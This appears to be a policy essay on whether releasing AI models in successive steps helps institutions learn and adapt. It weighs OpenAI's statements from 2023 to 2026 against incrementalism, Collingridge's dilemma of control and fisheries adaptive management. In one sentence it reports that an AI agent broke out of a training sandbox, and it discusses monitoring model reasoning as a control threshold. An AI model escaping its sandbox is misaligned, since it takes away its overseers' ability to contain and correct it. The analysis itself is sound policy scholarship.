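# Does Iterative Deployment Let Institutions Learn and Adapt to Advanced AI?

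## The claim that many small releases help society adapt

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI systems so that developers and society can learn from each one before the next. Its best-known advocate is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In *Ten years* (2025), a look back at OpenAI's first decade, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that early releases let people form intuitions so that "society and the technology can co-evolve". He called the strategy "one of our best decisions ever" and said it had become the industry standard.

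Iterative deployment is easy to confuse with staged release, in which a developer releases a single system in steps, by size, group of users or kind of access. A staged release ends once everyone has the system, while iterative deployment has no natural last step. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019, and Altman now traces iterative deployment to that release, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*.

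Advocates of iterative deployment expect it to help companies fix their products and to help institutions work out what to do about those products. Institutions here are bodies with standing rules and duties, such as legislatures, regulators, courts, school systems and large employers.

### OpenAI's case, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI made this argument in February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, in a statement of its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI generally smarter than humans. The company planned to release successively stronger systems and gain experience of running them, because it thought it would be better for AGI to arrive gradually than suddenly. A gradual arrival would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place, and to decide what they wanted "while the stakes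 are relatively low". OpenAI also argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan well in advance, and that the best substitute was "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

OpenAI wrote that if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted, "we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". Its examples of downsides were help for malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and a faster, unsafe race. The company did not say what measurement would show that the balance had shifted, or name anyone outside OpenAI who would decide. Elsewhere in the statement, it asked for independent audits before release and for public standards on when to halt a training run or withdraw a model. Even in 2023, OpenAI was not relying on small steps alone, since it also allowed that slowing down might be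 important to give society enough time to adapt.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025) gives a rationale for iterative deployment by contrasting two views of progress. If AGI comes as a sudden jump, today's systems are only practice for it, and developers should treat them with more caution than they seem to need. If AGI is one point along a series of steadily more useful systems, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI had moved from the first view to the second. Its case for deployment therefore depends heavily on whether progress is continuous in the ways that matter for safety. OpenAI itself warned that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expected that it might restrict some future models to trusted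 users, or release tools developed by an AI instead of the AI itself.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) applied a similar division to public policy. On one view, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, which spreads in ways that let people adapt and that conventional policy tools can handle. OpenAI placed AI about as capable as that month's systems in this category and wanted it to spread everywhere with minimal additional regulation. On the other view, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, develops and spreads at a speed humanity has never seen. OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much in that case and proposed working closely with the executive branches of several governments. In both cases, it wanted an "AI resilience ecosystem" modelled on the field of cybersecurity, and continuing measurement of AI's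 effects by labs and governments.

These recommendations are hard to reconcile with the 2023 statement, which counted time to put regulation in place as one of the benefits of going gradually. By late 2025 OpenAI was asking legislatures to add very little regulation while the models were still ordinary, and it expected little from regulation once they no longer were. That leaves little time in which a legislature could learn by regulating. Institutions do adapt in many ways besides passing laws, and a defender could add that rules written for weak models might become outdated. But OpenAI also described the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do as "immense", which suggests that releasing a capability does not by itself give the public much experience of it.

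### The proposal of 30 November 2026

OpenAI's position changed in stages during 2026. In April, *Our principles* allowed for periods when the company might "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". In September, *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and incident reporting. On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

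*People must remain in control of the future* proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. It also proposed that going past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place" (quoted in Downes, 2026, a commentary with the same title).

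The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A language model gives a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a body of text, so a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested this measure eight days earlier, in a passage reproduced in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He wanted developers to commit to a common limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Davidmanheim objects that the figure depends on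 how a developer splits text into tokens. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, uses many more tokens per word, so its models score lower per token and would look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's.

In principle, the new proposal is a large departure from 2023, when release was the default and evidence of harm would have been the reason to stop. It makes stopping the default at each threshold unless there is evidence of safety. Pachocki's version also limits development, whereas the 2023 condition applied to deployment. OpenAI's leaders have also changed their minds about what is feasible. In 2023, *Governance of superintelligence*, by Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, called stopping the creation of superintelligence "unintuitively risky and difficult" because it would require something like global surveillance. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin,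 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman have now written that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future.

Nobody can yet say how much the proposal would change. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Downes called the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its strongest models for a while in September after an agent broke out of a training sandbox. But that pause did not bind OpenAI's rivals, as a rule would.

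OpenAI still plans to proceed in steps, with successive thresholds and limits that rise with experience, but it has changed what must be learned before the next step. Its test for passing the first threshold is monitorability, meaning whether people can still keep track of what a model is doing. A lab could pass that test even if no school, court or ministry had adapted to AI.

### Three claims in one

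The difference between what a lab learns and what a ministry learns is easy to overlook in the general argument, because "we learn from releases" can mean several things. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

The most modest claim is that developers learn to fix their models. Enormous numbers of real users try things no test team would think of. The developer sees the failures in its own records and owns the model, so it can release a correction without relying on another organisation. OpenAI's early example was the move from the first GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT, which were easier to steer. The weakness, which OpenAI conceded in 2025, is that a lesson from one kind of training may not carry over to the next.

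The claim that institutions learn and change is much more ambitious. Legislators whose constituents use a technology can ask them how it is affecting their work, instead of having to choose between rival forecasts. OpenAI gives the example of jobs, where effects have been hard to anticipate because AI's strengths and weaknesses differ so much from people's. There is also a democratic argument that if capable models stayed in the laboratory, only the developer would know what they could do, and the public would have no informed say. Yet by April 2026, after more than three years of public releases, OpenAI itself was acknowledging that US institutions and safety nets were falling behind. Soribel Feliz, a former technology policy adviser for the US Senate, agreed in Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). Institutions can learn and still fall behind if the models improve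 faster.

Many small disturbances may be easier to absorb than one large one, even if nobody learns from them. A firm can replace two departing employees a month but would struggle to lose twenty-four in a day. Spreading out the shocks gives savings, retraining places and political patience a chance to recover. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that a major disruption to labour markets could bring instability that is harder to deal with than the early stages of automation. In a 2025 essay, summarised in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It's Going to Take a Long Time*, Altman says superintelligence will emerge slowly enough for people to get used to it. However, people can get used to something that is still harming them. Whether small steps help also depends as much on the time between them as on their size.

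These arguments are separate from the argument that society needs more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wants to slow AI research down, argues in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delaying superintelligence "gives society more time to prepare". A pause with no releases would also provide that time. A defence of iterative deployment therefore has to show that releases add something that waiting for the same period would not.

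### Adaptation, and learning by steps

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. They describe harm as a chain: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm results, and wider damage follows. Because their definition takes as given what developers build and who can get it, declining to build a capability or restricting access to it counts as modifying the capability, not as adaptation. Adaptation covers what everyone else can change later in the chain, through avoidance, defence or remedy.

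Their running example is a criminal who uses a language model to write spear-phishing emails, messages tailored to trick particular employees into giving up access to a company's systems. The company can practise avoidance by making staff contact details hard to find, and the state can help by credibly threatening punishment. Staff training and tight limits on who may open sensitive files are defence, since they make an attempt less likely to succeed. Planting false documents on the company's servers is a remedy, since it makes the stolen material worth less if the thief gets in.

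Societal adaptation is a repeating cycle in which people assess risks, assess possible responses, carry out the suitable ones and measure whether they worked. By this definition, neither patching a model nor staging its release is adaptation, though Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release because it gives others more time to adapt. Resilience is a society's capacity to keep the cycle going. Knowledge of a risk does not guarantee this capacity, as societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

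Two older ideas describe how institutions might learn from small steps. Incrementalism means making small changes to existing policy and correcting errors as they appear. Adaptive management means managing natural resources such as wildlife, fisheries and rivers so that each decision also tests competing explanations, and using the results in later decisions.

Suppose a town has too many accidents outside its schools. An incrementalist council lowers the speed limit slightly, waits for crashes or complaints, and adjusts again. A council using adaptive management would first write down competing explanations, such as that drivers go too fast or that parked cars hide the children, and then choose measures whose results could distinguish between them.

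The town can also learn in three ways. In trial and error, the council reacts to whatever happened last. In passive learning, it settles on the likeliest explanation, that speed is to blame, and lowers the limit everywhere, as it would have done even if it weren't trying to learn. It then revises its estimate as the yearly counts come in. In active learning, it lowers the limit at some schools and clears the parked cars at others, partly to find out which works. The drawback of active learning is that some children get the worse measure for a year, but a council that learns passively may never discover that the parked cars mattered. OpenAI's "feedback loop" could describe any of these, though releasing a model to everyone on the same day looks much like lowering the limit at every school at once.

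### The learning loop and the missing comparison

Whether a release has taught an institution anything depends on a sequence of events, the learning loop, and every link in it has to hold:

1. An effect of the release appears.
2. Someone measures the effect and attributes it to AI.
3. A body with authority to act hears of it.
4. That body changes something.
5. The change comes in time to matter.

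A school system could adapt to a new chatbot in five steps: pupils hand in machine-written essays, an audit establishes how many, the education ministry sees the figures, the ministry changes how schools assess coursework, and the change comes before a stronger model makes the new rules useless. A newspaper scandal about cheating shows only that an effect has appeared, and a parliamentary hearing shows that someone with authority has heard about it. If each step happened four times in five, independently of the others, all five would happen about one time in three.

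Attributing harm to AI may be the hardest part, because, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, AI's role is often indirect and diffuse, far more so than tobacco's. Measurement also needs a fixed baseline, which is a record of starting conditions to compare with every later step. Without one, people compare each release with the one before it and can miss a large total change.

Three kinds of failure recur later in this report. Drift occurs when a rule stays in place, or gradually slips, while conditions change. Capture occurs when the party under oversight comes to shape the evidence or the rules in its own favour. Lock-in occurs when each step makes going back harder, until it is no longer practical and institutions learn the correct lesson too late to use it.

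The loop is deliberately narrower than the adaptation cycle, which also includes preparing for harms before they occur. Bernardi and colleagues cite two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, that invested in hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities had spread. This was adaptation, but the agencies acted on foresight, so it is not evidence that institutions learn from releases.

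Even if institutions learn from each release and adapt, that does not show that iterative deployment helped them more than another approach would have. Altman may be right that it was OpenAI's best decision, but nobody can rerun the years since 2022 with every model held back for a single launch. Comparing institutions before and after a release does not settle the question, because they would have learned something in the meantime from published research and rival companies. A slower series of releases, early access for government testers, and a delay with no releases are all more realistic alternatives than a single launch. Iterative deployment could be better than a single launch but worse than any of these.

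So the evidence has to be indirect. Small experiments can test whether people and organisations learn more from gradual change. Fields such as fisheries have a longer record of managers trying to learn from their own decisions. AI cases can also be compared across countries, institutions and kinds of release. All of this evidence deserves limited weight. Legislatures may not learn the way volunteers in an experiment do, and fisheries managers don't have to deal with new abilities appearing every few months, as they do in AI. Companies also choose which models to release widely and which to withhold, so a lack of problems after a release may mean only that the model was harmless to begin with.

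## Arguments about when small steps teach and when they mislead

### The case against the complete plan

The case for making policy in small steps starts from the limits of planning and is much older than the debate over AI releases. Charles Lindblom, an economist at Yale University, made it famous in a 1959 essay on "muddling through". Lindblom (1961) then applied it to the US federal budget in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*.

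In the textbook account of rational decision-making, officials first set their objectives, then compare every way of reaching them and pick the best. The teaching notes *"Muddling Through"?* explain that the 1959 essay contrasted this "root" method with a "branch" method, in which people work out their goals and how to achieve them at the same time.

Lindblom thought the textbook method required more analysis than people could do. The federal budget ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings, and nobody could make all the comparisons needed for a full review. Congress split the work among subcommittees, but the parts of a budget affect one another, subordinates pass misleading accounts upwards, and each subcommittee develops its own goals. Splitting up the work lets people handle bigger problems, but only up to a limit.

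Values make policymaking as difficult as complexity does. Officials can rarely learn from elections what voters want on a particular policy, and people disagree even about which things are goals. Some want lower taxes for their own sake, while others see them as a way to reach full employment. Both groups can vote for the same tax cut, but they might never do so if they first had to agree on its purpose.

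Incrementalists consider only policies that differ slightly from the current one, study only the points on which the options differ, and treat each choice as one in a series. Lindblom compared them to shoppers who choose between apples and oranges without first ranking every possible basket of fruit. They also knowingly leave out important consequences, which seems like a serious defect, though Lindblom has an answer to it.

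Lindblom imagined a president who plans a large road-building programme to strengthen defence, reduce congestion and promote economic growth. The president's advisers ignore the profits of existing toll roads, the homes in the way and the deaths in crashes. When the plan reaches Congress, representatives of the toll-road authorities bargain for changes. Other groups wait and put pressure on the officials who carry out the programme. Years later, churches notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look for ways to win them back. Lindblom called this partisan mutual adjustment, in which each party responds to what the others have done and the system as a whole takes account of values that every individual decision-maker neglected.

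This requires less than the learning loop in one respect, because an institution can respond to a problem without knowing its cause. The churches need to notice that attendance has fallen, but not that the new roads caused it. A school could likewise bring back handwritten exams without establishing which chatbot wrote which essay. This works when treating the symptom is enough. It works less well for a government facing a fall in entry-level hiring, since retraining people for an AI economy would do little good if high interest rates were to blame.

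Lindblom's timetable is harder to apply to AI. He accepted that people might not act to protect a neglected value for a decade, until it was clearly in danger. Many effects of a road programme can be left that long, but AI goes through many generations of models in a decade. Mutual adjustment also depends on who can bargain. A family whose house stood in the way of a road may not have had anyone to speak for it in Washington, as the toll-road authorities did.

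Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, separates Lindblom's critique of full analysis from his argument for incrementalism in its place, and judges that the critique has held up well. OpenAI's 2023 case for gradual release relied on a similar critique. One can accept the critique and still doubt that a series of releases is a good substitute for a plan.

### Small steps can be fast

Two early critics, Yehezkel Dror in 1964 and Amitai Etzioni in 1967, saw incrementalism as a form of conservatism. Their worry is reasonable, because small changes to current policy make sense if the policy is roughly right and the problem stays much the same, but they work poorly for a problem that no policy addresses yet. Etzioni wanted a broad review of the options to set the direction, and small steps to follow it.

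*Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* gives the usual reply, that the critics confused the size of a step with the speed and direction of change. A regulator that tightens a pollution limit by 5% a year cuts it by about 40% in ten years, twice as much as a legislature that makes a single 20% cut each decade. In a 1979 sequel to his essay, Lindblom argued that small changes can even be faster, because they provoke less opposition than a grand reform.

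Incrementalism therefore needn't be conservative, but steps taken in quick succession are harder to learn from. If a regulator changes the limit every month, it will transform the policy before anyone can measure what the first change did. For AI, this problem matters more than the charge of conservatism, because hardly anyone accuses AI companies of moving too slowly.

In 1992, the policy scholars Weiss and Woodhouse questioned four standing criticisms of incrementalism: that it lacks goals, is conservative, applies to a limited range of problems and is hostile to analysis. They also complained that in three decades, scholars in their field had never made a sustained attempt to explain how officials could become better incrementalists. Without such an explanation, telling a ministry to learn from small steps is not much help.

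Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, argued that small, decentralised steps lose some of their advantage under certain conditions, though organisation theorists had tended to treat them as the rational response to almost any complex problem. He argued that these conditions were already implicit in the logic of muddling through, and that they help explain why some organisations with complex tasks become fairly centralised and planned. If he is right, the case for learning by release depends on what an error would do and how soon people would find out, as well as on how hard AI is to predict.

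### Trial and error with dangerous things

In 1988 Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist whose earlier studies of government budgeting followed Lindblom's approach, argued for handling physical risks by trial and error. He contrasted this with what he called trial without error, a rule that nobody may introduce a technology until its makers have solved the problems it will create.

Wildavsky's main objection to that rule was that it prevents learning. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors go uncorrected. People who accept small dangers early can avoid or reduce large ones later. Suppressing a risk in one place also tends to move it elsewhere, sometimes to people with no practice in dealing with it, while the people it used to threaten lose the practice they had. He also thought that arguments from catastrophe would rule out too much, because if the tiniest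 chance of irreversible disaster outweighed every other consideration, nobody could ever try a new chemical.

This argument is probably the closest the older literature comes to OpenAI's position in 2023, including the hope of making mistakes while the stakes are low. It is persuasive against a demand for complete safety, but less persuasive against a demand for some evidence of safety before a large step, such as OpenAI's later proposal that labs demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. It also rests on the assumption that the trials are small.

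Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, looked at cases where they are not. They agreed that people normally learn about complex problems by noticing their errors. But they found four features of environmental hazards that get in the way:

- **Scale.** Some trials expose a whole region, or the whole planet, so the first error can be a catastrophe.
- **Irreversibility.** A polluted aquifer can take centuries to recover, and an extinct species never does.
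- **Delay.** Persuasive evidence of the harm from the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to build up, and evidence on lead and asbestos took longer.
- **Number.** American companies used more than 60,000 chemicals, and simply collecting the information needed to rank them by danger might have overwhelmed the regulators.

How far AI shares these features depends on the harm. A chatbot that gives bad cooking advice has none of them to any serious degree, but a model that helps attackers break into power grids could have the first. The problem of number applies more widely, since a single model has thousands of uses and a regulator cannot watch them all.

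### The dilemma of control

Delay also makes a technology harder to control. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, known as the dilemma of control, in 1980. Early on, people can change a technology easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control "has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

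A series of small releases produces evidence earlier than a single large launch would, but each release also brings in customers, investment and new habits that make control harder. The series helps on balance only if knowledge grows faster than dependence, and small steps don't guarantee that.

Collingridge favored decisions that people can correct. He asked how long it takes to discover a mistake and how much worse it leaves people than the correct choice would have. He also asked how much the remedy costs to apply, which he called the control cost. If nobody knows the control cost beforehand, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, so that less money is wasted if the choice is wrong. He wanted society to keep several technical options available, too. For example, a country with many small power stations can change its plans more easily than one with a few huge ones, though it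 gives up some economies of scale.

Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge distinguished correcting a particular error from controlling a technology's direction. For example, a developer corrects an error when it stops its chatbot from inventing legal cases, but the question of whether courts should depend on chatbots at all is about direction. A long run of successful corrections can make that question harder to raise.

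Collingridge also described how experience can mislead planners through a "hedging circle". Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, and the forecast appears to come true. Investing in efficiency then looks riskier, although the planners never tested it. Similarly, rising use of an AI product is weak evidence that it benefits people. Each release encourages them to reorganise their work around the product, and they then use it more whether or not they are better off.

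Collingridge named four obstacles that keep people from correcting a technology even when they can see what is wrong with it. The most familiar is entrenchment, in which other things come to depend on the technology. Economists have since analysed this process in terms of increasing returns and lock-in.

Competition narrows the options once firms or countries all picture the same future, because they compete to get there first and stop exploring alternatives. Rivals do sometimes try different things, but they are less likely to when doing so looks like falling behind.

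Expert dogmatism is the third obstacle. Supporters of an established technology can escape criticism if scrutiny is light or not independent. Collingridge thought ordinary administrative rules made this worse by funding experts on different sides unequally and keeping important facts secret. A few specialists can also dominate a field. In the 1930s, a scientist named Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. More years of experience under that threshold would not have corrected it unless someone outside his circle had checked.

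The last obstacle is large scale. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, the US space shuttle, big irrigation schemes and prefabricated tower blocks. AI is hard to classify by these signs because a company can modify a model in days, but the data centres behind it take years to build and cost enormous sums. The product can therefore look easy to correct even though the investment is hard to correct.

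Collingridge's account is weaker on politics. He believed learning by trial and error requires different groups to share power, each with a veto. But as Genus and Stirling complain, he did not explain how to decide who counts as affected, or how weaker groups would get their way against stronger ones.

### Precautions before the first trial

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that the United States and other industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well, whereas the dilemma, taken literally, implies that nobody can control them. Some of these successes involved new technologies with familiar kinds of harm. A new type of engine, for example, still produces exhaust with familiar chemistry. Even so, governments generally let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they made manufacturers clean them up. The article concedes that this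 pattern counts as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without suddenly collapsing.

Civil aviation and nuclear power succeeded without relying mainly on lessons from serious accidents, which are too rare to learn much from directly. Relatively few organisations run these systems, and most are technically competent. They can build in several layers of protection so that one failure does not lead to the next. They also keep careful records of minor failures, which give warning of major ones.

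According to the article, risks are harder to manage when they work through newly discovered mechanisms, depend heavily on how people and politicians respond, or come from broad, poorly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to fit at least the last two descriptions. But some of its harms work in familiar ways. A company that already trains its staff to spot fraudulent emails, for example, is better prepared when AI begins to write them.

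Morone and Woodhouse were similarly puzzled. They had expected to find that the United States had regulated dangerous technologies badly, but found it had avoided catastrophe. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, managers, operators and designers all made errors, yet nearby residents received an average radiation dose below 1% of what they get from natural sources in a year. In their studies of toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, Morone and Woodhouse found pieces of a sensible strategy.

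Regulators took precautions at the outset, including some to limit the damage if prevention failed. They sometimes assumed the worst where they were uncertain, though Morone and Woodhouse would have liked them to do so more often. They tested for harm instead of waiting for it to appear, and set priorities among hazards. The Christian Science Monitor's *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks* also lists ordinary trial and error among the book's five classes of strategy. This approach still relies heavily on trial and error, but only after the precautions are in place.

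Work on splicing genes between organisms shows both the appeal and the limits of taking small steps. By 1988 scientists had done thousands of experiments without any known harm to health, and the burden of proof had moved to the critics. But researchers were beginning to release altered organisms outdoors and grow them in industrial vats, which created new risks that the laboratory experiments provided little evidence about.

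The evidence for the whole strategy is suggestive at best. Morone and Woodhouse admit that the United States may have been lucky, or that some of the harm, such as slow-growing cancers, may not have appeared yet. The good record they describe is also limited to the United States. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people.

Woodhouse and Collingridge later worked together on a version of these ideas that they called intelligent trial and error. It keeps Lindblom's small steps and adds initial precautions and deliberate monitoring. These additions are meant for cases that worried both of them, where the first error may do too much damage or go unnoticed for too long. They also make the method more demanding, since somebody has to pay for the monitoring and decide how much precaution is enough.

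### Conditions for learning by small steps

These writers differ in emphasis, and Collingridge's work covers more of the ground than anyone else's. But their arguments are broadly compatible with one list of conditions under which small steps are likely to teach people something useful:

1. The worst plausible error in a single step is one that people can survive and repair.
2. Errors come to light before many further steps have followed.
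3. Fixing a mistake, or going back, stays affordable.
4. Alternatives remain available and in working order.
5. People who do not profit from the technology look for errors and are free to report them.
6. Those who suffer the harm, or their representatives, have enough power to force a change.

They disagree most about what to do when nobody knows whether the first condition holds. Wildavsky would usually run the trial, because he expected the search for certainty to reduce safety overall. Morone and Woodhouse would take precautions against the worst case first and relax them as evidence came in. Collingridge thought society should avoid decisions that it cannot make in small steps. For AI, Morone and Woodhouse's answer seems the most sensible, since it allows learning without assuming that the first mistake will be small.

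They also differ over who does the correcting. Lindblom trusted ordinary bargaining to eventually reveal neglected harms, while Collingridge and Woodhouse wanted people to go looking for them. Bargaining takes fewer resources and needs no special agency, but it works badly for harms that are slow, widely spread or hard to trace, because people don't know to complain.

How well a release meets the conditions depends on the kind of release. A model that runs on its developer's own computers meets the third condition fairly well, because the company can see how people use it and can alter it, restrict it or switch it off within hours. But this also leaves much of the evidence of errors with the company, which has the most to lose from that evidence, and that is a problem for the fifth condition. Switching the model off also becomes harder as customers build products on it, and achieves little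 if a rival sells something similar.

A company that releases an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, cannot take the release back, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Open release does better on the fourth and fifth conditions, because outside researchers can examine the model without asking permission and a hospital that dislikes the new version can keep running the old one. It is therefore a reasonable way to learn about mild faults, but a bad way to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because if it can, nobody can recall the files.

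## Models of step size, delay and irreversible harm

A step small enough to be safe may be too small for anyone to learn much from it. Ecologists who manage fisheries and economists who study new technologies have built mathematical models of this problem. We can use these models to find out which assumptions an argument about gradual release depends on, but not to find out how dangerous AI is.

### Catching fish and learning about fish

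*Ecological Optimization and Adaptive Management* (Walters and Hilborn, 1978) reviews ways to set harvests for wild populations when nobody knows how those populations will respond. Each harvest yields both fish to sell and information about the stock. Engineers call the problem of pursuing both at once dual control. The two aims can conflict because the harvest that looks best on current knowledge is often one that managers have already tried many times, so repeating it reveals little.

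Suppose the managers of a salmon river let 1 million fish spawn in each generation, 2 million offspring return, and fishers catch the surplus of 1 million. Some biologists think the river is already crowded, so 1 million spawners is ideal. Others think it has spare room and that about 2 million would be better. Both theories fit a standard formula, the Ricker curve, in which S million spawners produce S × e^(a − bS) million offspring. Here a reflects how well the fish breed when there are few of them, and b reflects how much they suffer from crowding. The values a = 1.19 and b = 0.5 describe a crowded river, while a = 0.89 and b = 0.2 describe one with spare room. With 1 million spawners, both versions predict 2 million offspring.

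Managers who believe the river is crowded will keep leaving 1 million spawners, and 2 million fish will keep returning, as they expected. These returns are consistent with their theory but would be the same if it were false, so another fifty years of the same harvest would not reveal a mistake. Passive learning can settle on a wrong model in this way.

To tell the theories apart, the managers could close the fishery for one generation and let all 2 million fish spawn. About 2.4 million would return if the river is crowded, and about 3.3 million if it has spare room. If it is crowded, the test would reduce the catch by more than half a million fish over two generations. If it has spare room, fishers could catch almost 1.3 million in every later generation, which would make up for the closure within four generations. So the test could well be worthwhile, but the fishers who lose catch during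 the closure may have retired before the benefits arrive.

An earlier paper, *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems* (Walters and Hilborn, 1975), used the Ricker curve to work out how managers should vary harvest rates to learn more about a stock. By 1978, Walters and Hilborn were complaining that managers seldom treated failures as useful experiments: "we bury our mistakes instead of learning from them". They also admitted that nobody had consistently used any of the models they reviewed to manage a real population for a sustained period. US officials did later build competing models into their duck-hunting rules.

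Walters and Holling (1990), in *Large-Scale Management Experiments and Learning by Doing*, give an example of passive learning from the Florida Everglades, where the number of wading birds had fallen sharply. In 1985 officials began releasing water into the national park in a more natural seasonal pattern, because their best theory was that disrupted water flows had caused the decline. But some birds may have moved their nests to the Carolinas, or they may have needed the marshes at the system's edge, which farms and towns had drained. If either explanation was right, the birds would not recover, and monitoring inside the park would not show why.

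Walters and Holling also reported that when researchers computed the best harvest policy for a single population, allowing for the value of what managers would learn, it was usually either to ignore the uncertainty or to make a fairly dramatic change. Minor experiments reduced the harvest without helping managers learn much faster, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from small steps.

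This changes when managers have many similar populations or lakes and can treat them separately. Walters and Holling imagined ten such units and a new policy that would either halve the yield or raise it by 20%. If managers had to treat all ten alike and expected to learn nothing, they should try the policy only if they put the chance of failure below two in seven. If they could learn from the results and the units varied independently, it was often best to try the policy on only some of them. A developer that releases an AI system worldwide on a single day doesn't have this option.

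### How much a small step reveals

Suppose a school district increases its use of an AI tutor from zero to four lessons a week. Unknown to the district, the full change lowers the average test score by 4 points. Scores also vary for other reasons, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If d is the total effect and s is this standard deviation, then d = 2s.

One measure of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are if the harm is real than if there is none. When the harm is real and the noise follows a bell curve, the average natural logarithm of this ratio is d²/(2s²). If the district makes the whole change at once and measures scores once, this average is 2, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 7. That should worry the district, though it doesn't prove harm.

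Now suppose the district adds one lesson a year for four years and compares each year's scores only with the previous year's. Each step lowers scores by 1 point, a quarter of the total drop. Because evidence depends on the square of the effect, each comparison yields a sixteenth as much evidence as a single 4-point drop would, and all four together yield a quarter as much. Scores could fall by the full 4 points while the district has almost no reason to blame the tutor.

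If the district compares each year with a known baseline from before the tutor arrived, it sees drops of 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, which yield evidence of 0.125, 0.5, 1.125 and 2.

| How the district makes and checks the change | Expected evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One step, measured once | 2 | about 7 |
| Four steps, each compared with the last | 0.5 | about 1.6 |
| Four steps, each compared with a fixed baseline | 3.75 | about 43 |
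| One step, measured in each of four years | 8 | about 3,000 |

The fixed baseline makes a big difference, but with equal measurement a single large step still reveals much more than four small ones. Four steps against a baseline beat the single step only because the district measures four times instead of once. The reason to take small steps, despite the weaker evidence, is that fewer pupils suffer the full harm while the district is finding out. More than half of the evidence from the four steps comes from the last one. After two steps, the likelihood ratio is still only about 2, so a district that wants to stop early would have to act on weak evidence.

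These figures assume that each lesson does equal harm, that the noise is independent and equally large in every comparison, and that the full effect of one step is visible before the next. The figure for year-on-year comparisons is optimistic, because comparing two noisy years is usually noisier than comparing one year with a known baseline. If the tutor did harm only at four lessons a week, the first three steps would show only that fewer lessons were safe. Over four years, a new curriculum or a recession could also change the scores. A fixed baseline can't separate those effects from the tutor's, so the district would also need a comparison with similar schools that had not adopted the tutor.

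### When releases outrun corrections

In the example, the district also has as much time as it needs between steps, which AI companies may not allow. Suppose a company releases a model every 3 months, the harm from one of them becomes visible after 6 months, and the responsible institution needs another 18 months to put a remedy in place. The remedy arrives 24 months after the harmful release, by which time the company has released eight more models, counting the one due that month.

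Two of those eight are already in use when the harm first becomes visible, so investigators have to work out which of three models caused it. The remedy may also fit the old model better than the new ones. For example, a rule requiring schools to use a particular detector of machine-written essays could be useless by the time it takes effect.

The number of releases that come out during the total delay is the length of that delay divided by the time between releases. If the institution halves its response time to 9 months, the number falls from eight to five. If the company instead releases a model every 6 months, it falls to four. But if the company keeps improving its models at the same pace and splits each release into two smaller ones, the number rises to sixteen and the institution is no better prepared. The institution gains only if capabilities arrive more slowly or it responds faster.

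More users do not necessarily shorten the delay. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which comes from expanding a technology, from learning by waiting, which comes from the passage of time. Some side effects appear only with time. A company could put an AI tutor in every school next week, but it would still have to wait five years to see the tutor's five-year effect on pupils' reading.

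### Two economists' answers on speed

Economists have asked how fast society should adopt AI while still learning about its harms. Their answers differ largely because their models assume different sources of learning.

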